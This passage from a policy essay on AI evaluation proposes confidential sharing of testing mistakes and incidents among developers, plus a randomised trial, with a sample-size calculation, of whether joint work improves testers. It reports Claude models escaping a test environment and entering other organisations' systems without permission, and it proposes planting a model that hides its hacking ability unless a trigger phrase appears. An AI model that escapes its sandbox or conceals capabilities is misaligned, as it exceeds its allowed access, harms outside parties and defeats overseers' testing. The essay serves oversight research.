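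An outside evaluator can do work that requires access to a company's secrets. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers. They suggest letting only some members of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises. A contract could also let the evaluator tell other companies about ordinary testing mistakes, such as a scoring bug, after removing anything specific to the model.

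Dangerous information needs tighter limits. A transcript in which a model gives good advice on making a pathogen is useful to both trainee graders and terrorists. Testers could learn general habits on harmless material, since the methods that Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues used on a customer-service test would also find broken questions in a biology test. But the ratings of weight-loss surgeons suggest that skill may not carry over completely. A small group of vetted specialists would therefore still have to discuss the biology transcripts, preferably in a secure room and without taking copies home.

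Companies also fear that admitting a mistake to their peers will oblige them to report it to a regulator. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic recently disclosed four such mistakes, in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments. An early, frank account from the first company to have this problem might have helped the others, though outsiders can't tell whether it would have prevented any incidents.

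A law could protect what developers tell each other about an incident without exempting the incident from mandatory reporting. A company that has to report a break-in should have to do so whether or not it has told its peers, just as INPO's members had to report certain defects that a review uncovered. But telling peers about a near miss that the law doesn't cover should not create a new duty to report it. Aviation's reporting programmes offer staff similar protection. Brundage and colleagues propose a "safe harbour" from liability for researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice. This would protect people who look for problems, so a developer's staff would need similar protection when they admit to problems.

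The more privately practitioners talk, the more outsiders will suspect a closed club. Stan reports that Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. A club could also set standards too expensive for smaller rivals to meet, and Desai warns that costly assessments could exclude small developers. Opening every meeting to the public would probably end frank discussion, and WANO's chairman defended keeping nuclear reviews confidential for that reason. It would be better to keep the discussions private and publish evidence of what they achieve. Government testers and academics could attend, developers outside the club could send staff, and an independent organisation could publish how well members' testers did on prepared cases before and after they joined.

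### A trial with planted flaws

Researchers could also use those prepared cases to test whether contact with experienced testers adds anything to a written guide. They would first plant flaws in models and tests. One model might hide its hacking ability unless the prompt contained a certain phrase, and one test might mark correct answers as wrong. All the teams would receive the same guide. A randomly chosen half would also spend two weeks working through practice cases with experienced testers from another organisation. The other teams would practise on their own for the same two weeks, so that extra practice couldn't explain any difference between the groups.

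Every team would then investigate new cases, including some with flaws the guide doesn't mention and some with no flaw at all.

The number of teams depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. The figures that follow are an original calculation, not the result of a published study, and they rest on assumed success rates. Suppose teams with only the guide find half the planted flaws, and joint work raises this to three-quarters. The researchers accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size if it is real. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of attempts, *n*, that each half of the trial needs:

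*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*))]² ÷ (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

Here *p₁* is 0.50, *p₂* is 0.75 and *p̄*, their average, is 0.625. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The formula gives about 58 attempts in each half, where an attempt is one investigation of one flawed case.

This assumes that every attempt is independent. Attempts by the same team will resemble each other, because teams differ in how many flaws they find. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts per team and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With five attempts per team and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.8. Each half then needs 58 × 1.8 ÷ 5, or about 21 teams.

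| Flawed cases per team | Teams in each half | Teams in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 116 |
| 5 | 21 | 42 |
| 10 | 17 | 34 |
| 20 | 14 | 28 |

Giving each team more cases soon stops helping much, because another attempt by the same team adds little information about how other teams would do. Smaller effects also take far more teams to detect. If joint work raised the success rate only from 50% to 60%, a trial with five flawed cases per team would need about 140 teams in each half.

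Even 42 teams would be too many for the frontier developers. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement would have to supply seven each, and colleagues in different halves of the study would talk to each other. Outside evaluators are a better source, and researchers could recruit them from METR, Apollo Research, universities and the government testing institutes, keeping everyone from one organisation in the same half where possible. That would show whether joint work teaches the skill, but not whether rival companies would teach each other honestly. For some evidence on that, the researchers could offer some partners a prize for beating each other and see whether they shared less.

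A crossover design, in which each team experiences both conditions, would need fewer teams. Testers can't unlearn what they pick up in the first condition, so the researchers could give each team a different kind of flaw in each condition. Half the teams would do joint work on broken tests and use only the guide for hidden abilities, while the other teams would do the reverse. Each team would investigate five flawed cases of each kind, and the researchers could compare its results with and without joint work.

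On the same assumptions, this would take about 10 teams in total if a team's skill with one kind of flaw closely predicted its skill with the other, and 21 if the two were unrelated. The researchers should recruit a few more than the minimum, because the formula is less reliable for such small numbers. They might underestimate the benefit, because a team that learns from a visitor to distrust a low score on a broken test may start looking harder for hidden abilities too.
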